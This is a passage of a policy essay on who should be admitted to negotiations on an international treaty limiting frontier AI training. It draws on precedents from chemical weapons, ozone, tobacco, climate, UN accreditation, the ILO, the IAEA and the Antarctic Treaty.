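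Trial inspections probably did more for the Chemical Weapons Convention than the declaration did. From the late 1980s, governments sent teams into working chemical plants to find out whether inspectors could confirm, without learning trade secrets, that a plant was not making weapons. The governments reported the results to the negotiators in Geneva. The convention, which opened for signature in 1993, has an annex on protecting confidential information. During a challenge inspection, which one state can demand of another, the inspected state may cover sensitive equipment and negotiate which areas the inspectors enter.

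The convention also has thresholds of the kind a compute treaty would need. Phosgene, for example, was a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. A state must declare a plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of it a year, but the plant faces routine inspection only above 200 tonnes. Someone who runs such plants can tell a diplomat how many plants a threshold would cover.

American manufacturers later lobbied for ratification. Their trade association estimated that they could lose about $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out, because the convention restricts chemical trade with countries that have not joined. The Senate approved the convention in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26.

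The industry's actions are well documented, since governments circulated reports of the trials and the Canberra statement is public. The industry's effect on the outcome is harder to measure, because Iraq's use of chemical weapons in the 1980s and the end of the Cold War had given governments strong reasons of their own to agree.

When negotiators tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, the American drug industry's trade body opposed routine visits to its members' plants because it feared for their trade secrets. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, citing risks to confidential business information and national security, and the talks collapsed. Drug companies had no weapons business to protect, so an industry can resist a treaty merely because of what inspectors might see. AI developers may have similar concerns, because a stolen copy of a model or its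 training methods could be worth a great deal to a competitor.

### Industry experts on the ozone panels

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and aerosols, and halons, which were used to put out fires. CFC producers had fought regulation for a decade, but in 1986 DuPont, the largest, endorsed international limits. It feared that the United States would otherwise regulate alone and leave foreign competitors unregulated, and it expected to sell substitutes.

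Industry's most useful work came after states had signed. Article 6 of the protocol requires the parties to review their limits at least every four years with the help of expert panels. One of these, now called the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, reports on which uses of a chemical can end, how soon and at what cost. It sets out options for the parties, who make the decisions. Many of the experts on the panel and its committees work for companies that make or use the chemicals. Governments nominate them, but they serve in a personal capacity and must disclose their interests, under rules the parties tightened in 2012.

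In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson credits these assessments with much of the treaty's success. The halon experts, for example, found that testing, training and leaks released far more of the gas than fighting fires did, so users could cut emissions quickly without giving up fire protection. The protocol had originally only frozen halon consumption, but in 1992 the parties agreed that industrialised countries would end halon production by 1994 and CFC production by 1996, with exemptions for essential uses.

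This is the strongest evidence that companies can improve a treaty, because the panels' advice and the parties' decisions are both on record. But the case was favourable, since many companies on the panels could profit from a faster phase-out by selling the replacement.

The same treaty had more trouble with methyl bromide, a pesticide that strawberry and tomato growers used to fumigate soil. Industrialised countries were due to stop using it in 2005, except for critical uses. American growers said the alternatives were worse or too expensive, and their government won them large exemptions. Brian Gareau, in *From Precaution to Profit* (2013), describes how the growers' economic interests came to dominate arguments over what counted as a workable alternative. The treaty still had expert committees and disclosure rules, but this time an influential group of users expected to lose money.

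### Tobacco companies and Article 5.3

Article 5.3 of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, adopted in 2003, requires governments to protect their public health policies on tobacco from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". Guidelines that the parties adopted in 2008 describe a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry's interests and public health. Under these guidelines, governments should deal with the industry only when strictly necessary for regulating it, do so in public where possible, and keep its employees off their delegations to treaty meetings.

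Under the guidelines, governments should still get information from the industry by requiring tobacco companies to report on their production, manufacture, market share, marketing spending and lobbying. A regulator can legally require a company to provide information without giving the company any part in writing the rules.

WHO had good reason to be suspicious of tobacco companies. In July 2000 a committee of experts under Thomas Zeltner, a Swiss public health official, reported on company documents that American lawsuits had made public. The documents showed tobacco companies working to discredit WHO, cut its budgets and turn other UN agencies against its tobacco programme. The companies had also secretly paid scientists who appeared to be independent. This is better evidence of an industry's intentions than historians usually have, because it comes from the industry's own files.

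It is less certain whether Article 5.3 has worked. Governments apply it unevenly, and some have a stake in the industry. China's delegation to the original negotiations included officials from the state tobacco monopoly, and the Japanese government still owns about a third of Japan Tobacco. The later guidelines tell governments to treat state-owned tobacco companies like any others, but a rule about who is admitted cannot stop a finance ministry from protecting its dividends. A government that owned shares in an AI developer, or depended on one for its defence, would have a similar conflict of interest.

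### Counting fossil fuel lobbyists

At the annual UN climate conferences, companies usually attend through trade associations with observer status or on national delegations. Campaign groups, now mostly in the Kick Big Polluters Out coalition, count the fossil fuel lobbyists on the published participant lists. They found 503 in Glasgow in 2021, 636 in Sharm el-Sheikh in 2022, 2,456 in Dubai in 2023, 1,773 in Baku in 2024 and about 1,600 in Belém in 2025.

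These figures show that the industry has wide access to the conferences, and that many of its people attend on government badges. They are less reliable as evidence of a trend, because in 2023 the UN climate secretariat began requiring participants to disclose their affiliation, which made lobbyists easier to find, and the Dubai conference was far larger than the one before. The coalition counts anyone it can link to an organisation with fossil fuel interests, so its count could include an oil company's wind power manager and will miss lobbyists who hide the link.

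The counts are also weak evidence of influence. In Dubai, where the campaigners found the most lobbyists, governments for the first time called for a transition away from fossil fuels in energy systems. Large oil exporters send their own diplomats to resist such wording, and because the conferences work by consensus, they can block it without help from companies. A researcher would need drafts, messages or delegates' testimony to show that a lobbyist changed the text. A list of AI executives at a treaty conference would likewise not show whether they had influenced the treaty.

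### Which conditions hold for frontier training?

Companies were most helpful where they could keep their main business, wanted the same rules for their foreign competitors, and made technical claims that somebody else could check. These conditions suggest what might happen, but there are too few cases to prove that they caused companies to help.

| Condition | Chemical weapons | Ozone | Tobacco | Climate | Frontier training |
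|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies could keep their main business | Yes | Mostly, by selling substitutes | No | No, for coal, oil and gas producers | Depends on the treaty |
| Companies wanted equal rules abroad | Yes | Yes, among the main CFC producers | No | Some did | Some developers say so |
| Others could check their technical claims | Yes, partly through trial inspections | Yes, through competitors and users on the panels | Often only after lawsuits released documents | Largely, through public research | In part |

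The first condition depends on which treaty states negotiate. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets a compute ceiling below what many existing models used. In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were each releasing a model about every four to six weeks and preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Daily Sabah. The ceiling would quickly damage both businesses, and their lawyers would have a duty to look for ways around it. Scholefield and colleagues would instead stop only the training runs that a public institute judged too risky. Bengio similarly wants governments to license frontier AI as they license medicines and aircraft. Companies can operate under a licence, and some benefit from one, so the same developer could obstruct talks on a compute ceiling but take a constructive part in talks on licensing.

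The second condition seems to hold for some developers, at least in what they say. Anthropic has proposed a worldwide system for suspending frontier development, on condition that no competitor uses the pause to get ahead. Its internal guidelines distinguish what it refuses to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should avoid. DuPont took a similar position in 1986, when it accepted limits that would also apply to its competitors. Companies that sell to developers have different interests. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed with President Trump that there had been too much alarm about AI, the Los Angeles Times reported. A cap on training could reduce demand for Nvidia's chips even if states applied it evenly. Negotiators should therefore expect developers and their suppliers to give different accounts, and could use the disagreements to test both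 groups' claims.

The third condition is the weakest. Andrew Strait, who recently left Britain's AI Security Institute, told the Associated Press that there were no universal standards for testing the safety of AI systems. Experts surveyed by Ebner and colleagues considered sharing details of advanced models to be among the least feasible forms of cooperation. Outsiders can check some claims, such as how fast a chip runs, because cloud companies and universities use the same chips, but they cannot easily check a developer's account of how a given limit would affect its next model.

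Before they negotiate, states could hold trial inspections like those of the 1980s. An inspection team could visit a data centre during a real training run and try to measure the compute used without seeing the model or its training data. This would give negotiators evidence that did not depend on a company's word, and give developers an early chance to show which measures would expose their secrets. If a developer publicly supported a treaty but refused such a trial, governments would have some reason to doubt its support.

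### Should engineers replace policy staff?

In research at the Geneva Graduate Institute, Ebner and colleagues recommend giving priority to AI companies' technical teams in talks. Some of the experts they consulted complained that companies usually send policy or diplomatic staff rather than the people who design the models. Ebner and colleagues would use what the engineers say to teach officials about AI, but warn against treating it as reassurance that a company will behave well. They were writing about informal diplomacy, where nobody drafts binding text, and they did not test whether engineers give better information than policy staff.

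The proposal is sensible for factual questions. An engineer who has run large training jobs can say how often chips fail, how a developer might split a run across several sites, and what an inspector would notice. A policy officer would have to ask a colleague and might soften the answer when relaying it. Engineers may also disagree with their employers. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, resigned in September 2026 and called publicly for a pause in development, although he had to leave the company to do it.

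An engineer who still works for a developer has much the same conflict of interest as a lobbyist. The developer pays the engineer, often partly in shares, and can choose to send one who shares its views. Confidentiality agreements may also prevent the engineer from giving the most useful answers. Tobacco companies' hidden payments to scientists show the danger of trusting technical credentials alone. Engineers also usually cannot commit their company to anything, so a government that wants to know whether a developer would accept an inspection still needs to ask its executives or lawyers.

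The rules of the ozone panels would deal with some of these problems. Governments, rather than companies, would nominate the engineers, who would serve in a personal capacity and disclose their shares and other interests. They would answer delegates' questions alongside experts from competing developers, universities and public institutes, and put their main claims in writing so that others could check them. The engineers would leave before states bargained over the limits. Policy staff could still explain how a rule would affect their company, in open sessions where delegates know whose interests they represent.

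## Should admission follow formal status?

Formal status is a sound basis for deciding who votes on a treaty, but a poor one for deciding whose technical advice delegates hear. Relying on it treats states alike and avoids arguments over which outsiders are good enough. However, the UN's main accreditation rules exclude individual companies while admitting their trade associations, and in some UN talks a single government can exclude an outsider without giving a public reason.

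### The case for status

UN member states are equal in sovereignty under Article 2 of the Charter, so Nauru, with about 12,000 people, has the same vote in the General Assembly as China. Equal votes would matter a great deal in talks on frontier training, because only a few countries have companies that can train the most capable models. If a vote depended on that ability, most of the world would have to accept limits written by the countries whose companies created the risk. A treaty also needs the other countries to join, since a developer could move its chips to any country that stayed out.

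Formal status also changes slowly. A government knows years ahead that it may attend, and its opponents cannot remove it after hearing its position. A developer's rank in capability can change with a single model release, so a conference that admitted the five most capable companies might have to replace one of them halfway through the negotiation.

A state's delegate answers to a minister, and in a democracy the minister answers to voters. Governments have used this argument against campaign groups as well as companies. According to Durkee's *International Lobbying Law* (2018), a background paper for a UN panel on civil society found that many governments saw themselves as society's legitimate representatives because they were elected, and saw many accredited groups as lobbyists.

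The argument is weaker for governments that nobody elected. Szazi (2012), in *NGOs*, points out that voters do not choose the diplomats and officials who run international organisations either, and concludes that people should also be able to take part through non-governmental organisations (NGOs). But the public does not elect the heads of charities or AI companies, so Szazi's objection weakens the governments' claim without giving outsiders a better one.

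Admission by formal status also requires no one to assess participants' skill. To admit participants by skill, states would have to agree on what counts as skill, who measures it and who hears appeals, and each government would probably favour a test that its own companies could pass. Formal status can also be disputed, for example for territories without UN membership, but most governments' standing is not in doubt.

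### Legal personality and the 1949 opinion

International legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and duties under international law. States have it automatically. The International Court of Justice's advisory opinion *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949) is the leading authority on who else can have it. The General Assembly had asked the Court whether the UN itself could claim compensation from a state responsible for an attack on UN staff, after several such attacks, including the 1948 murder of Folke Bernadotte, the UN mediator in Palestine.

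The UN Charter did not settle whether the UN had international personality, so the International Court of Justice reasoned from the UN's purpose. It first observed that the subjects of a legal system need not all be alike, and that their nature depends on the needs of the community. Because states had given the UN its own organs and tasks and had promised to assist it, the Court concluded that the UN had a large measure of international personality, though it added that the UN was not a "super-state".

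The judges then applied a functional test. A state has every right and duty that international law recognises, while an organisation has those that its purposes and functions require. They reasoned that the UN must have the power to bring claims itself, because it could not work effectively if 58 or more foreign ministries had to act together each time. They ruled unanimously that it could claim for harm to the organisation, and by 11 votes to 4 that it could also claim for harm to the victims.

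The Court's reasoning gives a frontier developer little help, because the Court was concerned with functions that states had assigned and did not ask how well the UN performed them. A treaty would depend on what the developer does, but no state has given OpenAI or DeepSeek an international task. Ryngaert (2016), in *Non-State Actors*, thinks the reasoning could extend beyond international organisations, but only where states see a need for it. He describes states as the gatekeepers of the system.

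Ryngaert also warns against treating legal personality as a precondition for receiving rights. An organisation has personality because states have given it rights or duties, and only to that extent. If an AI treaty let developers appeal to an international panel against an inspector's decision, they would have legal personality for that purpose. Foreign investors already have comparable rights under investment treaties. Neither right would entitle its holder to attend the next treaty conference.

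Lawyers have tried for a century to give NGOs a firmer status. The Institut de Droit International, an association of international lawyers, drafted a convention on the subject in 1923. *Nongovernmental Organizations and International Law* (Charnovitz, 2006) identifies only one concrete achievement, a European convention of 1986 that had eight parties at the time of writing. It obliges each party to recognise the legal personality that an NGO has acquired in another, but does not make the NGO a participant in treaty-making. *Legal Consequences of Globalization* (Nowrot, 1999) argued that an international status would secure NGOs' right to take part and also make powerful ones accountable. States have preferred to give outsiders limited, revocable permissions.

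### How the UN accredits an organisation

Most of these permissions come from the UN's Economic and Social Council, known as ECOSOC. Article 71 of the Charter allows it to consult NGOs. The current rules are in ECOSOC's *Consultative relationship between the United Nations and non-governmental organizations* (1996), usually called resolution 1996/31. An applicant for consultative status must meet several conditions:

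- It works on matters within ECOSOC's competence and supports the aims of the UN.
- It has recognised standing in its field or represents a body of members.
- It has a headquarters, an executive officer and a democratically adopted constitution, and its members control its policies through voting or a similar process.
- It receives most of its money from members or affiliates, or explains why it does not. It declares any support from governments.
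- It has existed for at least two years.

An AI safety charity with no members and one large donor would therefore have to explain its membership and funding, however good its research. ECOSOC wants consultation to supply expert advice as well as public opinion, but most of its conditions concern representation. As Durkee points out, a body that mainly wanted expertise would examine applicants' scientific qualifications instead of their constitutions.

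The application goes to the Committee on Non-Governmental Organizations, which consists of 19 states that ECOSOC elects by region. Before the committee admits a national organisation, its home government must have a chance to comment, and the organisation may reply. The committee then recommends one of three forms of status, and ECOSOC decides. General status is for large organisations active in most of ECOSOC's fields, special status is for those with expertise in a few, and the roster is for those that ECOSOC may want to consult occasionally. An organisation with general status can propose agenda items and circulate statements of up to 2,000 words to the Council. One with special status can circulate statements of up to 500 words but can't propose agenda items.

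A charity founded in January 2027 could not apply until January 2029. If it met that year's 1 June deadline, the committee would consider its application in 2030, by which time states might have finished an urgent treaty.

A committee member can make the wait much longer by asking questions. The International Dalit Solidarity Network, which campaigns against caste discrimination, waited about fifteen years for consultative status while India sent it repeated questions. ECOSOC granted the status in 2022. In 2016 the committee refused status to the Committee to Protect Journalists, an American press freedom group, but ECOSOC overruled it two months later. Charnovitz notes that the UN panel on civil society concluded in 2004 that it was "essential to depoliticize the accreditation process".

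ECOSOC can also suspend an accredited organisation's status for up to three years, or withdraw it, for a pattern of unsubstantiated or politically motivated acts against member states. A group that repeatedly accused a government of hiding a large training run would need good evidence, because that government could ask ECOSOC to suspend the group.

A treaty conference run under the same resolution has a quicker procedure. Organisations with consultative status are normally admitted if they ask. Others send the conference secretariat an account of their competence, activities, finances and governing body. States have fourteen days to comment, and the applicant may respond. The secretariat then makes a recommendation to the states on the preparatory committee. If the committee has not decided within 24 hours of taking up the recommendation, the applicant receives interim accreditation.

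Accredited organisations may attend later sessions, submit papers and sometimes speak briefly, but under the resolution taking part "does not entail a negotiating role". An AI conference could use this procedure but ask organisations for better proof of what they know, since under the present rules they mostly certify themselves. Neither ECOSOC nor its committee independently verifies the claims in applications for consultative status, according to *Astroturf Activism* (2017) by the legal scholar Melissa Durkee.

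### Why companies arrive as trade associations

A company cannot meet ECOSOC's conditions because it has shareholders rather than voting members and is funded by sales rather than subscriptions. A trade association can, provided it is a nonprofit that answers to its members. Durkee found in the UN's database that 514 of the roughly 5,000 accredited organisations listed business and industry among their fields in October 2017. They included the World Coal Association, the World Nuclear Association and the International Chamber of Commerce, all with access to the same privileges as Greenpeace.

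The obvious candidate for frontier AI is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Delegates would learn more from its members than from the Forum itself, because an association tends to say only what all its members can accept. Members might disagree about a compute limit, for example, if it suited one and ruined another. The Forum would also struggle to explain how each member trains its models, and it could not speak for the Chinese developers, which do not belong to it.

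The nonprofit requirement could produce odd results. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring left a nonprofit foundation in control of the company, and that foundation could at least claim to meet the requirement. Anthropic could not, because it is a for-profit company, even though its charter includes a public-benefit purpose. Delegates could not tell from this difference which of the two would give them better information.

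Durkee argues that the accreditation rules are a weak form of lobbying law. Their drafters hoped that NGOs would make international organisations more democratic, so the rules focus on whether an applicant represents its members. A lobbying law would instead require people to disclose, in a register, whom they work for and what they want. In her view, the UN's rules are too strict in preventing companies from offering expertise openly, and too lax in not exposing companies that get in by other means.

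*Astroturf Activism* describes how companies set up or capture charities, slip past accreditation checks, or take over trade associations that claim to speak for a whole industry. The International Tobacco Growers' Association, for example, was a poor and disorganised farmers' group until Philip Morris, British American Tobacco and other companies turned it into an effective lobby. It then pressed UN agencies, in the name of farmers in developing countries, to oppose tobacco control. An AI developer could similarly pay for a group of start-ups or university researchers to argue against a compute limit. Delegates might take the group's views more seriously than the developer's.

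The tobacco example comes from company documents that Zeltner's committee examined for WHO. Durkee also cites a 2013 study in which 54 of 100 influential NGOs had a board member linked to the tobacco industry, but such a link does not prove that a company controls the NGO. She shows that businesses use the civil society route, but not how often this changes a treaty. Her account suggests that accreditation itself may give them little influence, because its most useful privilege is often access to the corridors and cafeteria, and much of the serious lobbying happens in national capitals before a conference begins.

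Durkee proposes either requiring registration and disclosure, so that delegates know who pays for a group's work, or giving businesses a formal place in an institution's decisions, as some public-private health funds do. Winship (2017), in *Business Lobbying Goes Global*, observed that Durkee's first article only sketched these remedies. Her later article develops them by comparing the rules of many organisations. International organisations have moved in both directions. According to Durkee's *How International Organizations Regulate Lobbyists' Access*, the World Health Organization has tightened its controls, while the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria gives outsiders a more direct part.

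Disclosure would suit a treaty conference better, since states would still make the decisions and a developer could appear under its own name. It would also be a small change, because applicants for conference accreditation already have to list their funding sources. The conference could publish those lists and add the contracts, shares and computing credits an applicant has received from AI companies.

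### One objection is enough

In some UN talks, states use a no-objection procedure, which admits an applicant unless a state objects. The UN working group on cybersecurity, which met from 2021 to 2025, adopted such a rule in April 2022 after months of argument. Organisations with ECOSOC status only had to tell the secretariat that they wanted to attend. Other organisations, including companies, went on a list, and any state could strike out a name. The objecting state could give the chair its general reasons but did not have to.

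Before the July 2022 session, states excluded about thirty organisations. Russia reportedly made most of the objections, and Ukraine blocked several Russian organisations. The excluded organisations reportedly included Microsoft and the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a coalition of technology companies. Microsoft had helped defend Ukrainian networks and had published a report on Russian cyberattacks a few weeks earlier. This may explain the objection, but the procedure did not require governments to explain their objections. The working group therefore met without a company that had direct knowledge of the attacks it was discussing.

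The rule is severe because so many states can object. Suppose each of the UN's 193 members had only a 1 per cent chance of objecting to a company, and each decided independently. The company's chance of admission would be 0.99¹⁹³, or about 14 per cent. This is only an illustration, since governments do not decide independently, but some of them would probably be much more than 1 per cent likely to object to a well-known developer.

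A frontier developer's own government could block its admission, and so could a foreign government. An American administration that shared David Sacks's suspicion of Anthropic's motives could keep the company out. China could object to OpenAI, and the United States could respond by objecting to DeepSeek. The conference would then hear from no developers in the two countries whose companies matter most to a limit on training.

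A developer on good terms with its government could still send an engineer as an adviser on the national delegation. If its government was hostile, another state could invite the engineer, who would then speak for that state and might find that hard to justify at home. An association with ECOSOC status could also attend under rules like those of the cyber talks. Both routes would make it harder for delegates to tell whose views they were hearing.

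A conference could reduce the damage by requiring states to give a written reason for each objection and letting a majority overrule it. But governments accepted the no-objection procedure in the cyber talks because they could not otherwise agree to admit any outsiders. If the United States or China refused to join AI talks without such a veto, the other states might sensibly accept it, because both countries' participation matters more to a treaty on frontier training than that of any one company's engineers.

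### Where international organisations have opened up

The cyber talks ran against a long trend towards letting outsiders take part in international organisations. *Explaining the Transnational Design of International Organizations* (Jonas Tallberg, Thomas Sommerer and colleagues, 2014) covers 298 bodies within 50 international organisations from 1950 to 2010, and records whether, and how far, their formal rules gave access to NGOs, companies and other outsiders. Access had grown in every region and policy area, but bodies dealing with security remained among the most closed.

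Tallberg and colleagues attribute most of the variation to three factors. Organisations open up when they need outsiders' knowledge or services, and when more of their members are democracies. They stay closed when governments fear for their sovereignty. A body negotiating compute limits would badly need developers' knowledge, but governments also value AI for defence. The dataset therefore suggests that states would let outsiders help with technical work but exclude them from the final bargaining. The dataset is only a rough guide, because it covers standing organisations rather than single treaty conferences, ends in 2010, and measures formal access rather than influence.

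### Votes for employers and workers

The International Labour Organization (ILO), founded in 1919, goes furthest in giving outsiders formal status. Each of its 187 member states sends four delegates to the annual conference: two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. All four vote individually, so a country's workers' delegate may vote against its government. The conference needs a two-thirds majority to adopt labour conventions, which are treaties on subjects such as working hours and child labour. Ryngaert treats the ILO as one of the few cases in which non-state actors directly help to make international law, but he doubts that states should invite NGOs into negotiations more generally.

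Governments still control the last step, since a convention binds only the states that ratify it, and this makes the votes of non-state delegates easier to accept. Those votes still give the delegates real power. In 2012 the employers' group disputed whether ILO rules protected a right to strike, and the committee that reviews countries' compliance failed for the first time to agree on a list of cases.

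Governments nominate the employers' and workers' delegates, but Article 3 of the ILO's constitution requires them to do so in agreement with the most representative organisations in the country. Anyone who thinks a government has broken this rule can complain to a credentials committee of one government delegate, one employers' delegate and one workers' delegate. The conference can then refuse the delegate by a two-thirds vote. In the cyber talks, by contrast, an objection led to exclusion without a hearing.

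The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, interpreted the rule in 1922 in its first advisory opinion. The Dutch government had chosen a workers' delegate backed by three union federations with about 282,000 members between them. The largest single federation, with about 218,000, objected that the seat belonged to its own candidate. The Court sided with the government because the rule referred to "organisations" in the plural and the delegate had to represent all the country's workers. It said that size mattered but was not the only measure of how representative an organisation was. A government should seek agreement among all the main organisations and, if this proved impossible, do the best it could.

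An AI version might give each country two government delegates, one delegate for developers and one for people exposed to the risks of AI. If adopting a text required two-thirds of the votes, the developers could not block it with their quarter alone. They would need just over another twelfth of all votes, which slightly more than one in six government delegates could supply. If every government delegate voted for a limit and every developer delegate opposed it, it would pass with the support of at least two-thirds of the delegates for people exposed to the risks.

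These figures assume that every country fills all four seats. This is realistic in the ILO, because every country has employers and workers, but most countries have no frontier developer. If only countries with developers could fill the developers' seat, the United States and China would have more votes than Kenya, and states would no longer be equal. If banks, telephone companies and other users of AI filled the empty seats, the industry group would consist mostly of people who had never trained a frontier model.

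The ILO's test of representativeness would also be difficult to apply. Employers' groups and unions can count members, but a country's AI developers could be measured by number, revenue or training compute, each with a different result. If one company used 45 per cent of a country's training compute and three others shared the other 55 per cent, the reasoning of the Dutch case would allow the government to give the seat to a candidate backed by the three smaller companies, even if only the largest could train a frontier model. There is also no agreed way to count the people exposed to the risks, since almost everyone is exposed.

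States would do better to copy the ILO's credentials committee than its practice of giving votes to employer and worker delegates. If an AI conference reserved a few observer places for industry, developers could nominate candidates jointly, and competitors could challenge a nomination before a small panel. The conference could exclude a nominee only by a two-thirds vote, so a single hostile government could not do it.

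## Should admission follow demonstrated capacity?

Demonstrated capacity is a good reason to let someone advise a treaty conference, but not to give them a vote. States have tested capacity before, in nuclear energy, Antarctic research and seabed mining, and the governments that judged it usually had an interest in the result. In an AI treaty, reserving places for those who can train the largest models would also reward the activity that the treaty aims to limit. States could greatly reduce these problems by counting other abilities, such as assessing models or carrying out inspections, and by letting every state keep its vote.

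### Participants instead of subjects and objects

Traditional doctrine distinguishes the subjects of international law, which make the rules and hold rights under them, from its objects, which the rules only affect. States are subjects and companies are objects. Rosalyn Higgins, a British lawyer who later became president of the International Court of Justice, found this distinction unhelpful. In *Problems and Process* (1994) she called it "an intellectual prison of our own choosing" and preferred to speak of participants.

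Higgins drew on the New Haven School, a group of lawyers around Yale who, from the 1940s, studied international law as a continuing process of decisions rather than a fixed body of rules. They held that anyone who makes claims in that process or influences its outcome takes part in it. McCorquodale (2006), in *Beyond State Sovereignty*, compares this with national law, where company law and family law involve different people. He also quotes the Austrian lawyer Christoph Schreuer, who wrote that "what matters is not the formal status of a participant" but the functions it performs. By this reasoning, a developer would count as a participant in talks on compute limits because it runs the training that the treaty would regulate.

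McCorquodale gives examples of non-state actors doing work that traditional doctrine reserves for states. Conservation groups did much of the early drafting of bird-protection treaties, and one group later provided administrative support for a treaty's secretariat. Some NGOs have signed memoranda of understanding on threatened species alongside governments. Large companies instigated or helped to draft international economic agreements, including TRIPS, the 1994 agreement on intellectual property.

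These examples show that outsiders influence treaties, but not which outsiders states should admit. The companies behind TRIPS wanted stronger protection for their patents and copyrights, and their success doesn't prove that they deserved to help draft the agreement. If influence alone justified admission, the best-funded lobbyists would have the strongest claim. The participant view is still useful because it focuses on what an applicant can do for a treaty, though states would still have to decide which abilities matter.

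### Four kinds of capacity

An applicant to AI talks could claim the capacity to train frontier models, assess them, carry out treaty duties or represent other people, but few applicants would have all four capacities.

A frontier developer knows from experience how large training runs work. But the ability to build a model does not show that the developer can judge its dangers fairly or should decide how much risk the public must accept.

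Showing that an organization can assess AI models requires different evidence from showing that it can train them. A public institute may discover that a model can help an attacker break into a power grid even though the institute could never have trained the model. To show that it can do this work, the institute needs skilled testers, enough access to the model and a record of findings that others have confirmed. Developers also assess their own models, but they have a financial interest in the results.

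Governments have most of the capacity to carry out treaty duties, since they can admit inspectors, require companies to register chips and stop a training run. Some companies have part of it too. A cloud provider can report how much compute its customers use, and a chipmaker can record where it sends its products. The Netherlands has no developer to rival the largest American ones, but it controls exports of ASML's lithography machines. It could therefore do more to enforce a treaty than a country with a stronger developer but no means of inspecting it.

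An organisation has the capacity to represent others when identifiable people have authorised it to speak for them and can replace its leaders if it represents them badly. A trade union can show this with membership records and elections. A safety researcher, however expert, usually cannot, and neither can a developer with hundreds of millions of users, because using a product does not authorise its maker to speak for the user.

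If a conference combined these abilities into one score for "AI leadership", a developer's technical strength could hide its lack of a public mandate. It would be better to match each ability to a task. For example, someone who has trained AI systems would be qualified to answer questions about training, and someone who has assessed them to advise on tests.

Demonstrated capacity becomes "earned capacity" when someone other than the applicant has checked it and it gives the applicant a right to take part. The term does not appear to be established in law, but states have used the idea in at least three areas.

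### Board seats for the most advanced nuclear states

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has used a capacity test to fill some seats on its Board of Governors since it was founded in 1957. All members sit in the General Conference, and the smaller Board carries out the agency's functions between conferences. Under Article VI of the IAEA Statute, the outgoing Board designates the ten countries with the "most advanced" atomic technology, which also covers how they produce source materials, chiefly uranium and thorium. If any of eight world regions has no member among the ten, the Board adds the most advanced member from that region. The General Conference elects another 22 members, which brings the Board to 35, and each Board member has one vote.

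The Statute does not define "most advanced". During the 1956 negotiations on its text, Egypt argued that countries claiming nuclear superiority should have to prove it, according to agency archives described in Mayhew's *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (2026). In 1982 Spain proposed a more exact test, which would have given designated seats to the countries with the most nuclear generating capacity, based on figures verified by the agency, but members never adopted it. In 1988 a working group tried six formulas for sharing out seats and reported "the futility of adopting any single factor". A later expert group found some agreement on which criteria should count but could not agree on how to weight them.

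The Board has therefore relied on custom and politics. The ten states that held seats in 1957 as the most advanced, worldwide or in their region, all held designated seats in 1973 too, as did West Germany and Italy. In 1977 the Board gave South Africa's designated seat to Egypt. That may have been the right decision, but the Board made it mainly because most members objected to apartheid, even though South Africa had the more advanced nuclear industry.

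The test has probably helped the agency survive, because the United States and the Soviet Union both had seats throughout the Cold War and so had a reason to keep working through it. Belgium, which then supplied much of the world's uranium from the Congo, argued similarly in 1956 that without the producers there would be no agency. A treaty on frontier training would likewise achieve little without the countries that host the leading developers and make the chips.

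The negotiation of the Statute is a closer precedent for a treaty conference than the Board seats, which give members power in an existing organisation. According to Mayhew, the United States first drafted a text with seven other states and sent it to 84 governments, 40 of which commented. Twelve states, several of them major uranium producers, then revised it in Washington in early 1956. When 86 states met in New York that autumn, members of the smaller group defended what they called a "delicate balance" on Board seats. The conference adopted neither of two amendments that would have secured more representation for Africa and the Middle East. Each of the 86 states had a vote, but most had joined the negotiation too late to change the composition of the Board. An AI conference could repeat this pattern if a few capable states negotiated the difficult articles in advance.

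### Antarctic votes for scientific research

Twelve states signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. Under Article IX, a state that joins later may take part in decisions only while it shows its interest in Antarctica by "conducting substantial scientific research activity" there. The treaty's examples are setting up a research station and sending a scientific expedition. States with the right to take part in decisions are called Consultative Parties. NTI's *Antarctic Treaty* counted 29 of them in 2024, along with 28 parties that had no vote.

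Pannatier's *Acquisition of consultative status under the Antarctic Treaty* explains that the twelve original parties have a permanent right to attend the decision-making meetings, while later entrants have it only as long as they carry out substantial research. No later entrant has lost its vote for doing too little science.

Existing Consultative Parties judge new applications by consensus, so any one of them can block a newcomer. Canada and Belarus applied unsuccessfully in the early 2020s. According to the meeting records quoted in Shibata (2024), some parties doubted the quality of Belarus's science and the range of its programme. Others accepted that Canada supported polar research but thought it had reported too little activity in Antarctica itself.

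The objection to Canada is open to dispute. *Demonstration of “substantial research activity” to acquire consultative status*, a study of publication records, found that Canada, Denmark and Switzerland might reasonably claim research activity comparable with that of existing Consultative Parties, even without their own stations. Publications do not measure everything the treaty requires, since a scientist in Ottawa can write about ice that another country's expedition collected, but the figures suggest that Canada had a serious case.

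Politics may explain the result better than science does. Klaus Dodds, an Antarctic expert at Royal Holloway, University of London, told CBC in 2025 that Russia had led the opposition to Canada because of Russia's ally Belarus. Diplomatic Courier reports that Ukraine and 17 other parties rejected Belarus in 2024. The head of Ukraine's Antarctic centre said the reason was Belarus's support for the Russian invasion and its work with scientific institutions in occupied Crimea. Ukraine's objection alone could have blocked Belarus, so the other 17 show that opposition was widespread, though some of those governments may have had real doubts about Belarus's research.

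The 2026 meeting admitted no new Consultative Party either, according to Opinio Juris' *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty* (2026). In its account, the status formally depends on science and legal compliance but in practice also requires political consent. An AI conference would have the same difficulty if China could reject an American developer's technical record, or the United States a Chinese developer's, without independent review.

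### A seabed claim for thirty million dollars

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea put deep seabed mining under an international authority. Companies had already spent heavily searching for nodules, potato-sized lumps that contain manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt. Resolution II, adopted with the convention, protected those early investments.

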